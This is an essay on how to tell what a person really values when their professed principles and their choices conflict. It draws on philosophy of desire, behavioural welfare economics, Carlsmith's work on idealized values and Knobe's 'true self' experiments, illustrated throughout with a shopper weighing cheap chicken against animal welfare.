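On the forum LessWrong, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a test that doesn't depend on any of these definitions. He imagines being on a diet and feeling an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. If there were instead only a red button that would teleport a cookie from the shop to his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed his urge to eat the cookie. If someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be upset to learn later that he had eaten one cookie fewer.

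Alexander compares the dieter with Timmy, a child who wants to be an astronaut. Timmy would press a button that made him one, but he would refuse to press one that removed the wish, because then he would never become an astronaut. He would be angry if someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school. Alexander concludes that Timmy has a preference, which stays the same when the situation changes, while the dieter has only an urge.

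Watson made a similar point in 1975. An unsatisfied desire can be unpleasant, which gives a person some reason to satisfy it, but a tranquilizer or a cold shower would relieve the discomfort just as well. When people value something, they want the thing itself, so getting rid of the desire would not help.

Maya's professed value could fail the test. If she would refuse to lose her concern for chickens because one fewer person would then be trying to spare them, the concern resembles Timmy's wish. But if she would be relieved to lose it because it only spoils her dinner, it resembles the urge for a cookie, however sincerely she professes it.

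Readers of Alexander's post found cases in which the test gives awkward answers. One pointed out that people who want heroin invent new ways to get it rather than just repeating what worked before, so they seem to be pursuing a goal, as with Timmy's wish. Yet many of them would press a button that removed the desire and consider the problem solved, as with the urge for a cookie.

Another reader said that he hates how much he procrastinates but avoids trying techniques to stop, because he fears they might work. Others reported the same thing. This is harder to explain away than addicts putting off rehab. As Alexander noted, rehab means a long, unpleasant time without the drug, and the benefits come much later, so an addict could avoid it and still be willing to press a button that ended the addiction. The procrastinator fears the cure itself, so he seems to be refusing to lose a desire that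 he disowns. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple.

People may also want to keep a desire that did not come from any judgment about what is good. Watson observes that we get hungry whatever we think about food, but most of us would be sorry to lose our hunger and live on tasteless capsules. We value eating partly because we get hungry. If Maya loves roast chicken, she might refuse to press a button that would remove her taste for it, and also one that would remove her concern for chickens. We would then know from the test that neither is a mere urge, but not which matters more to her.

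### Why should a higher desire have the last word?

Watson raised a now-standard objection to Frankfurt. Suppose Maya wants the cheap chicken but also wants to spare the bird, and wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt would say that the second desire represents her because a higher desire supports it. Watson replies that the higher desire is only another desire, so adding higher desires "is just to increase the number of contenders." Maya might care as little about her higher desire as a wanton cares about his cravings. If a desire can represent her only when a higher one supports it, then the higher desire needs support too, and the series never ends. If the higher desire can represent her without support, it is unclear why the lower ones could not.

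Frankfurt had anticipated the problem. He said a person can end the series without being arbitrary by committing decisively to one of their first-order desires, which leaves no question about higher desires open. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. He added that if the commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action, and higher desires are no longer needed to explain anything. Frankfurt later proposed that it is enough for the person to be satisfied with the higher desire, meaning they have no still higher desire to be rid of it. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many philosophers find this too weak, since a desire can go unchallenged for no good reason. For example, Maya may be satisfied with hers in this sense only because she never thought to question it.

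Michael Bratman replaces the higher desire with a policy. In his view, a desire is Maya's own if she has a policy of treating it as a source of reasons when she decides what to do. A policy seems to have more authority than a wish because people use policies to organize their lives over time. Maya's policy might guide what she puts on shopping lists, orders in restaurants and cooks for guests. Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether she could have such a policy while believing that the desire gives her no real reason to act. If she could, they doubt that the policy makes the desire hers in any important sense. If she couldn't, having the policy amounts to having a belief about what is worth doing, which was Watson's view.

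Watson's account avoids this regress because it does not start from desires about desires. Maya first concludes that buying the chicken is wrong, and that is why she does not want to act on her desire to buy it. Watson adds that people cannot step back from all their values at once, because they can reject some only by relying on others. That seems right, but it shows only that Maya needs some values from which to judge. She could still give up any particular one, including her view of chickens. It also does not show that her judgment of what is best represents her better than something she loves but does not think best.

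Watson later doubted this himself. In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), he wrote that people sometimes throw themselves without regret into things they don't judge best, because they find them fun or thrilling. Suppose Maya eats roast chicken with her family every Sunday. She thinks it is wrong, but she looks forward to it all week and has no wish to stop. Unlike the unwilling addict, she isn't struggling against a desire that feels alien to her. Yet Watson's original account treats both as acting against what they most value.

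Metapsychology's review of *Agency and Answerability*, a collection of Watson's essays, describes his later, more complicated view. He distinguishes motives that have force regardless of what a person endorses or cares about, things the person cares about, and things the person values or endorses as a project, principle or end. Maya's impulse to grab whatever is on offer might be a mere motive, her Sunday lunch something she cares about, and the welfare of chickens something she endorses. We can still say she "values" only what she endorses. But if she cares about the Sunday lunch, her not endorsing it no longer shows that it isn't really hers.

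Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a related objection. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink did not move her, but the desire may still be central to who she is, and it could be disingenuous of her to disown it. They suggest that, in one ordinary sense, a desire is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it stays stable as she has new experiences, learns and reflects. They contrast this with a student whose enthusiasms are too brief to show who she is. She comes home from college a vegetarian and a socialist, then becomes a vegan and a communist, and before long is eating meat again and has become a libertarian.

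If Maya has wanted cheap chicken for twenty years and started worrying about farms after a documentary last month, the wish for cheap chicken is more her own in this sense. If both have lasted twenty years, both are hers. But Sayre-McCord and Smith stress that a desire's robustness doesn't show that a person *should* have it, since an addiction or a childhood trauma can also make a desire robust. In their view, valuing something requires believing that it is good as well as robustly desiring it. So an alcoholic's desire to drink can be thoroughly hers even if she doesn't value drinking.

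### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that Jim is someone's property and that helping him escape is stealing. He feels so guilty that he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong and was too weak to do right.

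"The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (Jonathan Bennett, 1974) made the case famous among philosophers. Bennett described it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy wins. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged the strain that mass murder put on those who carried it out, but held to his principles. We are glad that Huck, unlike Himmler, didn't act on the principles he endorsed.

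If endorsement determines a person's real values, it seems to follow that Huck really values property rights above Jim's freedom. Yet his concern for Jim seems both deep and his own. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck, after so much time with Jim, has come to see him as a person like himself. She thinks this recognition, rather than a blind impulse, moves Huck, even though he could not state it as a principle. Sayre-McCord and Smith agree that Huck is responding to evidence of the humanity he shares with Jim.

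Defenders of endorsement can accept that Huck values property rights more and say that his values are bad. His conduct was better than his principles, but that doesn't show that it was more truly *his*. We may want to credit what he did to the real Huck because we admire it, and experiments can test how far moral approval affects such judgments. If a man were convinced that all people are equal but, through long habit, kept failing to help black neighbors, few of us would say that his habits showed a wisdom that his principles lacked.

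They could also say that Huck never really endorsed slavery and had only absorbed the views of his town. Watson says something like this about a person who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong and still feels an aversion to it, but sees no justification for staying married. Watson does not count the aversion as a value, even if the person would express it by saying that divorce is wicked. But Huck does think there is a justification for returning Jim, since he thinks Jim belongs to someone. Better information and reasoning might have changed his mind, but that bears on his idealized preferences, not on what he endorses.

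Sayre-McCord and Smith hold that Huck acts freely, because he is responding to good reasons, but not autonomously, because he isn't acting on his values. They say that valuing something requires believing that it is good, and Huck believes that helping Jim makes things worse. Oddly, this implies that Huck doesn't value helping Jim, even though he eventually decides he is willing to go to hell for it. It would be more natural to say that he values Jim but doesn't know how to fit that into what he believes about right and wrong.

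Huck's case gives us a reason to ask what Maya is responding to when she shops, though it doesn't show that her shopping is wiser than her principles. If she buys cheap chicken because it is nearest to the till, we learn little from her choice. But if she buys it because her children have been eating badly and this is the one dinner they finish, she may be responding to something important that is missing from her principle that nobody should buy this meat.

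### Approval learned from others

People tend to approve of what those around them approve of, and this can affect what they think as well as what they say. Suppose Maya has lived with a vegan for years. At first she only pretended to agree, but now she finds on reflection that she does. One might argue that social pressure produced this attitude, that attitudes produced by pressure aren't a person's own, and that her endorsement is therefore evidence of her housemate's values rather than hers.

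Pressure can also hide a wish without removing it. Some people grow up being taught that sex is shameful, come to believe it, and still feel ashamed after they marry. Advertisers describe desserts as "sinful" because the word makes people want them more. A value that a person endorses mainly in reaction to other people's disapproval may hide a preference for what those people condemn.

But the claim that pressure disqualifies an attitude would rule out too much. Maya's taste for cheap chicken also comes from other people, including the parents who cooked it and the companies that advertised it. If outside influence disqualified a value, she would have hardly any left, professed or practiced. Other people are also sometimes right. A child may resent being pressured not to gorge on sweets, then grow up, eat as many as they like for a while, feel sick, and see for themselves that the advice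 was good.

Watson's divorce example suggests that it is better to ask whether Maya still sees a reason for a value, apart from what people would think of her, than to ask where the value came from. The value's effects on her life may also help us judge. If a norm helps people achieve their other aims, that counts in its favor, while a cycle of shame and indulgence suggests that they have absorbed a prohibition without agreeing with it. If Maya feels guilty every week and changes nothing, she fits that second pattern, but she also fits the pattern of someone who really cares about animals and is weak-willed.

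Self-image is a subtler source of endorsement. One of Alexander's readers said that when he tells himself he wants to do something, he often partly means that he wants others to see him as the kind of person who does it, or that he is afraid of not being one. This is a particular problem for theories that rely on desires about desires. Maya may want to care about chickens, and want that care to guide her shopping, only because she would like to be a compassionate person. She would then have the second-order volition Frankfurt describes, although her interest is in herself.

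We can try to separate these motives by asking her "Is it bad for a chicken to live like that?" instead of "Would you like to be someone who cares about this?", which invites her to think about her own character. This fits Watson's claim that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. If she can explain what is bad about the chicken's life, and would think it just as bad if nobody ever learned her opinion, her concern is probably more than a flattering picture of herself. The method can fail, because someone with that self-image will also have learned the right answers.

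### Does the rest of the mind get a say?

Alexander proposed the button test in a dispute with Robin Hanson. In an earlier post, Alexander had written that conscious minds are potentially rational, informed by morality and capable of experience, while unconscious minds are not, "so who cares what they think?" Hanson was among many who objected. He thought this was biased against the unconscious mind and that a fair solution would be a compromise between the two minds' interests.

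Alexander replied that one can only negotiate with something that has preferences. Offering a tornado some empty villages to destroy in return for leaving the real ones alone would be pointless, because a tornado doesn't want to destroy villages and just goes where the weather takes it. He thought that the unconscious similarly has only tendencies, like the urge for a cookie, and would not keep its side of a bargain. It may still be wise to give in to these tendencies sometimes, but to prevent worse trouble rather than to be fair to them. Foresters, for example, allow small controlled burns because putting out every fire leaves more fuel for a large one.

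Maya might therefore allow herself chicken on Sundays and buy none during the week. Hanson could approve of this as a fair settlement between two parts of her, and Alexander as a way for one part to manage the other. They would disagree if she found a painless way to stop wanting chicken. Alexander would consider the problem solved, but Hanson would have to ask whether this was unfair to one part of her.

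Alexander admitted, half joking, that his argument came from the conscious side, since those were the thoughts he could write down. This is a difficulty for anyone who appeals to reflection, because if we ask people to reflect on whether their reflective judgments should count for more than their other motives, we should expect them to say yes.

His replies to readers also weakened the contrast he had drawn. One argued that people's conscious moral principles are themselves attempts to describe reactions they don't consciously control. For example, someone adopts a tidy theory, learns that it would favor a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller and happier one, recoils, and then revises the theory to fit that reaction. Alexander accepted that "conscious" and "unconscious" were poor terms, and that it would be better to distinguish desires that fit a person's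 self-image from desires that clash with it.

Even this difference seems to be one of degree. Another reader said that his wish to browse a website feels alien when he should be preparing for a job interview, but acceptable once the interview is over. Someone else reported some success bargaining with himself, although he sometimes broke the deal and got away with it.

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, the programmer Wei Dai proposed a simple model of the mind in which professed values serve hidden ones. The "master," which stands for unconscious processes, has the goals of health, sex, status and power, but no direct control over what the person does. The "slave," which stands for the conscious mind, chooses the person's actions and words. It seeks pleasure, avoids pain, and pursues whatever other values the master has given it. The master controls the slave by handing out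 pleasure and pain and by changing those values, and the slave is normally unaware of this.

The model explains how someone could be both sincere and self-serving. A mathematician sincerely says that he loves numbers for their own sake, but the master gave him that love as a way to gain status. Then he suddenly feels that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics. A politician sincerely seeks power to help people, then loses interest in helping them once her power is secure. In Maya's case, the master might have made her care about animals because her friends admire it, while leaving her free to buy cheap chicken where no friend will see.

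Dai asks whose preferences count as the person's own, and finds a difficulty with each answer. If we treat the two parts as one individual, the master's goals seem to be the real values and the slave's values only means to them. But only the slave is conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. If we count only the slave's values, what the person values will depend on when we ask, because those values change with circumstances. The remaining option is a compromise between master and slave, which Dai takes to be Hanson's position, though he says he doesn't understand the reasoning behind it.

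The model is a thought experiment, and it fits some facts badly. One reader objected that far more people have worked hard at mathematics than could have gained much status from it. He thought it more likely that humans evolved a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, and that this sometimes leads to interests that serve no hidden purpose. If so, there may be no master whose goals compete with Maya's concern for animals, even if she picked it up from her friends.

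The same reader asked why it should count against a value that we came to hold it partly by chance. People fall in love partly by accident, and most of them stand by it on reflection. That seems a good answer to worries about where Maya's concern came from, but not to the worry about whether it will last. If she would stop caring about chickens as soon as she moved to a city where nobody admired her for it, her housemate would have some reason to hesitate before spending her money on them, even though she endorses the concern today.

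## Would better information and reasoning single out one set of values?

Maya's words and her purchases may both rest on mistakes. She might buy cheap chicken because she wrongly thinks the free-range label is a fraud, and she might say that nobody should buy cheap chicken because she has never worked out what a poor family would eat instead. Without such errors, her words and deeds might agree. What she would then prefer, called her idealized preference, would be a good candidate for what she really values, and we would not have to choose between her words and her deeds.

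Economists who hope for this try to "purify" preferences. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) uses as its main example the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want policymakers to make people better off by those people's own standards. Thaler and Sunstein say that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An economist who purifies Maya's preferences tries to work out what she would choose with all four, and treats any other choice as a mistake.

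Sometimes it is easy to tell what people would choose with better information and reasoning. When energy companies sell the same product on complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers want to pay less and have made a mistake. They contrast this with an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and some money valued the mug at $3.12, while students who had just received one wanted $7.12 to give it up. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, so the students' reasoning seems to have gone wrong somewhere, but nothing shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

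Some philosophers express the same hope in the view that something is valuable for a person if they would value it with better knowledge and reasoning. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives examples that make this view attractive. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause, but she would reject her passion if she learned that it came from wanting to impress a friend.

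Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a version for the whole of humanity as the goal for a very powerful AI. He called it "coherent extrapolated volition" (Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people, improved in these ways, would want the same things.

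LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds the condition that we "were more the people we wished we were." The person Maya wishes she were depends on what she already endorses, so this condition is not a matter of information or reasoning. The proposal has a way to handle disagreement between people, but it assumes that each improved person would have a definite view.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

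Infante and colleagues tested that assumption with a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man, goes to a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit. He prefers whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay slightly extra for it. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows everything in every publication and database. The question is whether the cake's position would still affect his preference.

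Infante and colleagues have two replies to the objection that a cake's position wouldn't matter to someone who reasoned well, because moving a cake doesn't make it any better. One draws on the game theorist Michael Bacharach, who pointed out that people can describe the same choice to themselves in different ways. Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back." He is inconsistent only if the cake at the front and the cake at the back count as the same thing, and decision theory has no rule for deciding that. This reply seems weak, since Joe would probably agree that it is the same cake.

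The other reply starts from the concession that position is no reason to prefer anything. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that does not tell him how much enjoyment is worth a given gain in health. He could apply a formula for this if there were one, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that one exists. Suppose, then, that he can't settle the choice by reasoning. He still feels Joe's inclination toward whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His self-control can't help, because it only lets him carry out a decision, and he hasn't reached one.

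If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit. An economist could not discover that ranking by studying Joe, because Joe never had it.

The thought experiment shows that a perfect reasoner's choice *could* depend on the position of the cake. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because it assumes that reasoning gives no verdict. Unlike Joe, Maya starts with the verdict that nobody should buy this meat. If a super-reasoning Maya still believed that after everything she learned, she wouldn't buy the cheap chicken, wherever the shop put it. But she might end up thinking only that the bird's life matters a lot and that money matters too, and then reasoning would give her no verdict, as with SuperReasoner.

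### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Infante and colleagues concluded that preference purification treats people as if each had an "inner rational agent," a perfectly consistent chooser trapped in a faulty psychological shell. Hausman, whom they had criticized, replied that he could tell what Joe would prefer without believing in any such agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets, and he would choose fruit over cake if he were thinking clearly. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias, for instance by displaying cake and fruit equally prominently. He thought the sound objections to purification were the familiar ones, that purified preferences are hard to discover and that a government that promotes them may fail to respect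 people's actual choices.

In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered that their objection is more fundamental, because there is no general reason to think that such preferences exist. They use "inner rational agent" to mean only a capacity to reach the same judgments in every setting, and they think Hausman assumes that Joe has this capacity.

Infante and colleagues fill in Joe's story to show this. He cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and although he admires resolve, he thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. At the counter, when he is hungry, he weighs these and chooses the cake. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to buy fruit, he would have regretted that at the counter. An advocate of purification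 suggested asking Joe which setting best represents his true self. They reply that his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

They also doubt that experiments can be free of bias. An experimenter can find out which of two things someone prefers by offering a choice between them or by asking how much money each is worth to the person. Neither method is obviously unfair, but for some pairs of options the two give systematically different results.

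Joe's two regrets may not be equally good evidence. If he regrets eating the cake for days, wherever he is, but regrets having to eat fruit for only a few minutes, the first regret seems to show more about him. The same is true of Maya if she is sorry about the chicken all week but about the £3 only at the till. This isn't proof, because it assumes that an attitude deserves more weight when it lasts longer or appears in more settings, but it gives Hausman some reason to trust Joe at the mirror.

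Lukas Beck defends purification without relying on the inner agent. He imagines a version of the person changed only as much as needed to make their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together as rationality requires. The purified preferences are this version's preferences, whatever mental process would produce them. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him. To be rational he must also intend to choose the fruit, so he needs to replace his intention to have the cake.

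But Joe could become just as consistent by dropping his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Beck admits that there may often be several equally small changes that would work. Dropping a general aim like health may create new conflicts with Joe's other attitudes, which is one reason to keep it. If there is still a tie, Beck would break it with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of.

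Maya could also become consistent by giving up either the cheap chicken or her principle. If she votes to ban cages and argues with her friends about meat, dropping the principle would disturb more of her attitudes than changing her shopping would. But if the two options tied, Beck's tie-breaker would be little use, because Maya's principle is about the welfare of chickens and the tie-breaker depends on what is good for her, which might well be saving £3 a week.

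### Choosing a flat

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that purification can fail even if it needs no inner agent and even if rationality does require a complete and consistent ranking. In her examples, you are choosing between two flats to rent. Flat A is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat B costs the same and is large and close to nature, but has a long commute and tacky fixtures. You might prefer A after an annoying journey and B after seeing beautiful pictures of nature in the letting agent's office, although you agree that neither the journey nor the pictures should affect your decision.

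Three other flats cause a different problem.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If you prefer whichever of two flats is better on more counts, you prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. Your preferences form a circle. If you started with C, a letting agent could charge you a small fee to swap it for D, then again to swap D for E and E for C, and you would end up with the same flat and less money.

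Thoma accepts that rationality therefore requires you to break the circle, but you can do so by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the one between C and D makes C best, reversing the one between D and E makes D best, and reversing the one between C and E makes E best. Consistency alone doesn't determine which preference to reverse. Your desires might, if you clearly cared more about the commute than about nature, but perhaps you have never settled how much each is worth.

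Calling yourself indifferent does not solve this. Suppose you are indifferent between C and D, and D's building has flats of every size. The largest is clearly better than C, so on the standard theory there must be an exact size at which flats in that building become better than C. Thoma thinks your attitudes need not determine that size.

Attitudes can also be imprecise in other ways. You may want a tasteful flat, but "tasteful" has no sharp boundary. In a row of flats running from tacky to tasteful, each might differ from the next by something as small as a door handle. You might be indifferent between any two adjacent flats and still prefer the last to the first. To be consistent, you would have to prefer one flat to the one next to it somewhere along the row, but your wish for a tasteful flat doesn't determine where.

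People may also have no settled attitude to risk. Thoma's example is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. You first choose between €250 million for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 89 pay €250 million, ten pay €1.25 billion and one pays nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second.

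Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. In the first choice, both options pay €250 million on the same 89 tickets, and in the second, both pay nothing on those tickets, so only the other eleven can give a reason to prefer one option. In both choices, one option pays €250 million on all eleven, and the other pays €1.25 billion on ten of them and nothing on the last. According to the theory, anyone who prefers the safer option in one choice should therefore prefer it in the other.

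The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, gave the usual inconsistent answers when he first met the puzzle. According to Infante and colleagues, he then asked himself whether he would swap a certain prize for a 10-in-11 chance of one five times as large, found that he wouldn't, and changed his second answer. Savage thought he had corrected an error, but the theory implied only that his two answers were inconsistent. Someone else could have kept the second answer and changed the first.

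The fallacy in Thoma's title is to conclude that because people *should* have precise preferences, an economist can measure their interests precisely. The conclusion doesn't follow if several precise rankings would suit a person's desires equally well. Until the person settles on one, there may be no fact about which option is better for them by their own standards. Thoma adds that there may be no such fact even afterwards, if the person picked a ranking arbitrarily to be consistent and their desires are as vague as before.

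Thoma considers only choices that affect the chooser, but her point seems to carry over to Maya's principles. Suppose Maya would certainly buy the free-range chicken if it cost 10p extra and certainly wouldn't at £10 extra, but her views on animals and money don't settle what she should do between £2 and £4. To be consistent, she would need to choose a limit and stick to it, but £2.50 and £3.50 would do equally well. By imagining her as more rational, her housemate could find out what she would "really" want at 50p extra but not at £3. The argument therefore doesn't make everything about her values indeterminate.

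Thoma suspects that economists who give one precise answer anyway often fill the gap with their own values. Discussions of nudging, for example, tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier of two foods. She sees two honest alternatives. Economists can leave some options unranked, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel do, or openly bring in values other than the person's own, preferably under democratic control.

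### Settling for less than perfection

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes between a person's actual, ideal, and informed preferences. Ideal preferences would require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and he considers them an untenable standard. Informed preferences are those a person can form with accurate information and careful judgment. He thinks that satisfying these is what makes a person better off, even if the preferences are incompletely informed and partly inconsistent.

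Fumagalli replies to Infante and colleagues that we can check whether someone is well informed and reasonably consistent without assuming an inner agent. He also thinks people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing from their choices. He cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to revise them once they noticed the circle. This is good evidence that people want to be consistent, but it doesn't show that each person had only one acceptable way to break the circle, since a circle can be broken in several places.

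Fumagalli accepts that the result may be a range. If the amount people will pay for something depends on how a question describes it, economists may be able to set only an upper and a lower limit. In Maya's case, someone would tell her how the birds live and whether the label is honest, give her time to think, and perhaps learn that a better life for the chicken is worth between £2 and £4 to her. That range would be much more useful to her housemate than a guess about what she would want if she knew everything, and it is consistent with Thoma's view that some questions about price have no right answer.

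In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches looks for a person's true preferences in their commitments instead of in what they would choose if they were perfect. His example is Joe, who is committed to his own health. Joe thinks he has good reasons to value it, feels positively about it, and treats it as a fairly fixed point when he decides what to do. If Joe makes and keeps to a plan that suits this commitment, his choices express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences.

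Joe's plan covers a long series of choices, which changes what counts as a mistake. If he chooses fruit 99 times out of 100, he still eats healthily, so his plan can allow occasional cake. DesRoches admits that there is no exact number of cakes at which a diet becomes unhealthy. Joe can also reconsider and give up his commitment, and then choosing cake is no longer a mistake.

Suppose Maya has 100 shopping trips ahead of her. At the till, she always wants to buy the cheap chicken on this trip and the free-range one on all the others. If she gives in each time, she will buy 100 cheap chickens. But even at the till, she would rather buy 100 free-range chickens than 100 cheap ones. Her choices therefore add up to a series she likes less, both at home and in the shop. So we can call giving in each time a mistake without saying that Maya is wiser at home than in the shop.

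DesRoches allows exceptions for very strong temptations. Joe may give in to a craving if, even while he feels it, he would be willing to give in to every other craving of the same strength. Similarly, Maya could buy the cheap chicken in a week when the car has broken down if she would accept doing so in every equally bad week.

This is a good answer for someone who has such a commitment, but it assumes much of what Infante and colleagues question. In their story, what Joe cares about most shifts with his surroundings, whereas DesRoches assumes that Joe's commitment to health stays the same at the counter and at the mirror. If Maya at the till would rather buy 100 cheap chickens, the two Mayas disagree about the whole series, and the argument gives no way to choose between them. DesRoches acknowledges that the argument applies only to people who have a value commitment and recognize that they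 have, roughly, a self-control problem.

### The slaughterhouse and the year of poverty

Thoma asks what happens when several rankings fit the desires a person already has. Carlsmith points out that learning can also change those desires, and that it may be impossible to say whether a change has corrected a person's values or replaced them. He imagines a robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a particular part of its program. Its makers could make it better informed and check that its goal was still the same. Human values are mixed up with our beliefs and habits rather than written in one place. Since we idealize people to find out what their values are, we can't use those values to check that the idealizing has gone well.

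His example of a novel shows the difficulty. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a book with no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to you. If a fully informed person must have read everything, you would be an egoist after idealization. You would then say that the book had shown you something, though now you might say that it would brainwash you. You can know exactly what the book would do to you and still not know which description is right.

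An idealized person becomes stranger as their information becomes more complete. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can't explain to him why this is good, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He wonders whether it understands something precious that he can't, or has merely become alien to him. Some philosophers ask instead what the idealized person would want for the *actual* person. This at least avoids giving Carlsmith what the idealized version wants for itself, but he would still need a reason to trust its advice.

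Maya could face this problem without a vastly more powerful mind. She already knows that the birds suffer and that some people have little money. If she spent a day in a slaughterhouse and saw the suffering, she might decide that hardly any saving could justify buying the birds. If she instead spent a year in poverty and stood in a shop with £5 to last until Friday, she might decide that "nobody should buy this meat" is something only comfortable people say. Either experience would correct a failure of imagination without teaching her anything false.

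Even if a fully informed Maya had both experiences, their order might matter. If she visited the slaughterhouse first, she might live on lentils during her poor year and become proud of it. If the poor year came first, she might watch the birds die and think mainly about the badly paid people doing the work. Her decision would also depend on how fresh each memory was. Requiring both memories to be equally vivid assumes that a day in the slaughterhouse and a year of poverty deserve equal attention.

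Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure. The first is to look for one that is best whatever the person's attitudes, and full information is the most promising candidate. But Maya could know all the facts and still not know how to weigh them, and she may end up with different values depending on how she learned them. The second is to use the procedure she herself favors. But she may be undecided about that too, and if she isn't, her opinions about how to reflect would overrule everything else she cares about, and it isn't clear why they should. The third is to use the procedure she would favor if she were idealized, which is circular because we would already need a procedure to idealize her. It also isn't enough that she would approve of a procedure after going through it, since successful brainwashing could pass that test.

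He concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless the person chooses to give it some. Choosing which self to listen to is therefore partly a choice about what to value. Maya's vegan housemate might propose the slaughterhouse, and her father, who grew up poor, might propose the year of poverty. Both could truthfully say they want her to be better informed, but each would have picked the experience that favors his own view.

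Carlsmith allows that different procedures may still agree on a lot, and Maya's two experiences conflict less than they seem to. The year of poverty gives her a reason to stop blaming people who can't afford better chicken, but much less reason to excuse herself, since she can afford it. Both informed versions of Maya might agree that someone with her income should pay 50p extra to spare a bird a miserable life, but disagree about paying £3 extra. Her housemate could act on the 50p judgment with some confidence, whichever version he listened to.

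## What do people go by when they say what someone really values?

Like Maya's housemate and father, other people may favor their own views when they judge what someone really values. They may call one side of a conflict "real" because they approve of it. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this by giving people short stories about inner conflict and changing which side is morally good.

### The same conflict with the sides swapped

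Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder published the basic experiment in 2009. In one of their stories, Jim believes he ought to advance the interests of all people equally, whatever their race. But he sometimes feels a pull in the other direction, acts on it, and ends up promoting racial discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull. In the paired story, Jim is in much the same position as Huckleberry Finn. He lives in a racist culture and believes he ought to advance his own race at the expense of others, but he sometimes feels a pull toward equality, acts on it, and wishes he could stop feeling it.

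Both Jims act on a feeling that they reject. Someone who judged only by what the Jims endorse would say that neither values what his feeling leads him to do, and someone who judged only by their actions would say that both do. But people tended to say that the first Jim does not value discrimination and that the second does value equality.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates. Each student read one story and rated whether Jim "actually values" equality or discrimination despite his conscious beliefs, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average rating was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. Since 5 is the midpoint, the students only leaned toward saying the second Jim values equality, but they were fairly clear that the first does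 not value discrimination.

When the researchers asked how far Jim's beliefs and feelings drew him toward what he did, readers gave nearly the same answers for both stories. This suggests they didn't doubt that the second Jim really holds his racist beliefs. Their answers differed more for his "true self," meaning the person he is deep down. They were more willing to say that it drew him toward equality (4.07) than toward discrimination (5.63).

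Newman and colleagues conclude that people assume everyone has a true self that inclines them to behave well, and that people count a feeling as one of Jim's values if they think it comes from his true self. They tested whether the same assumption could explain three other judgments that vary with moral approval.

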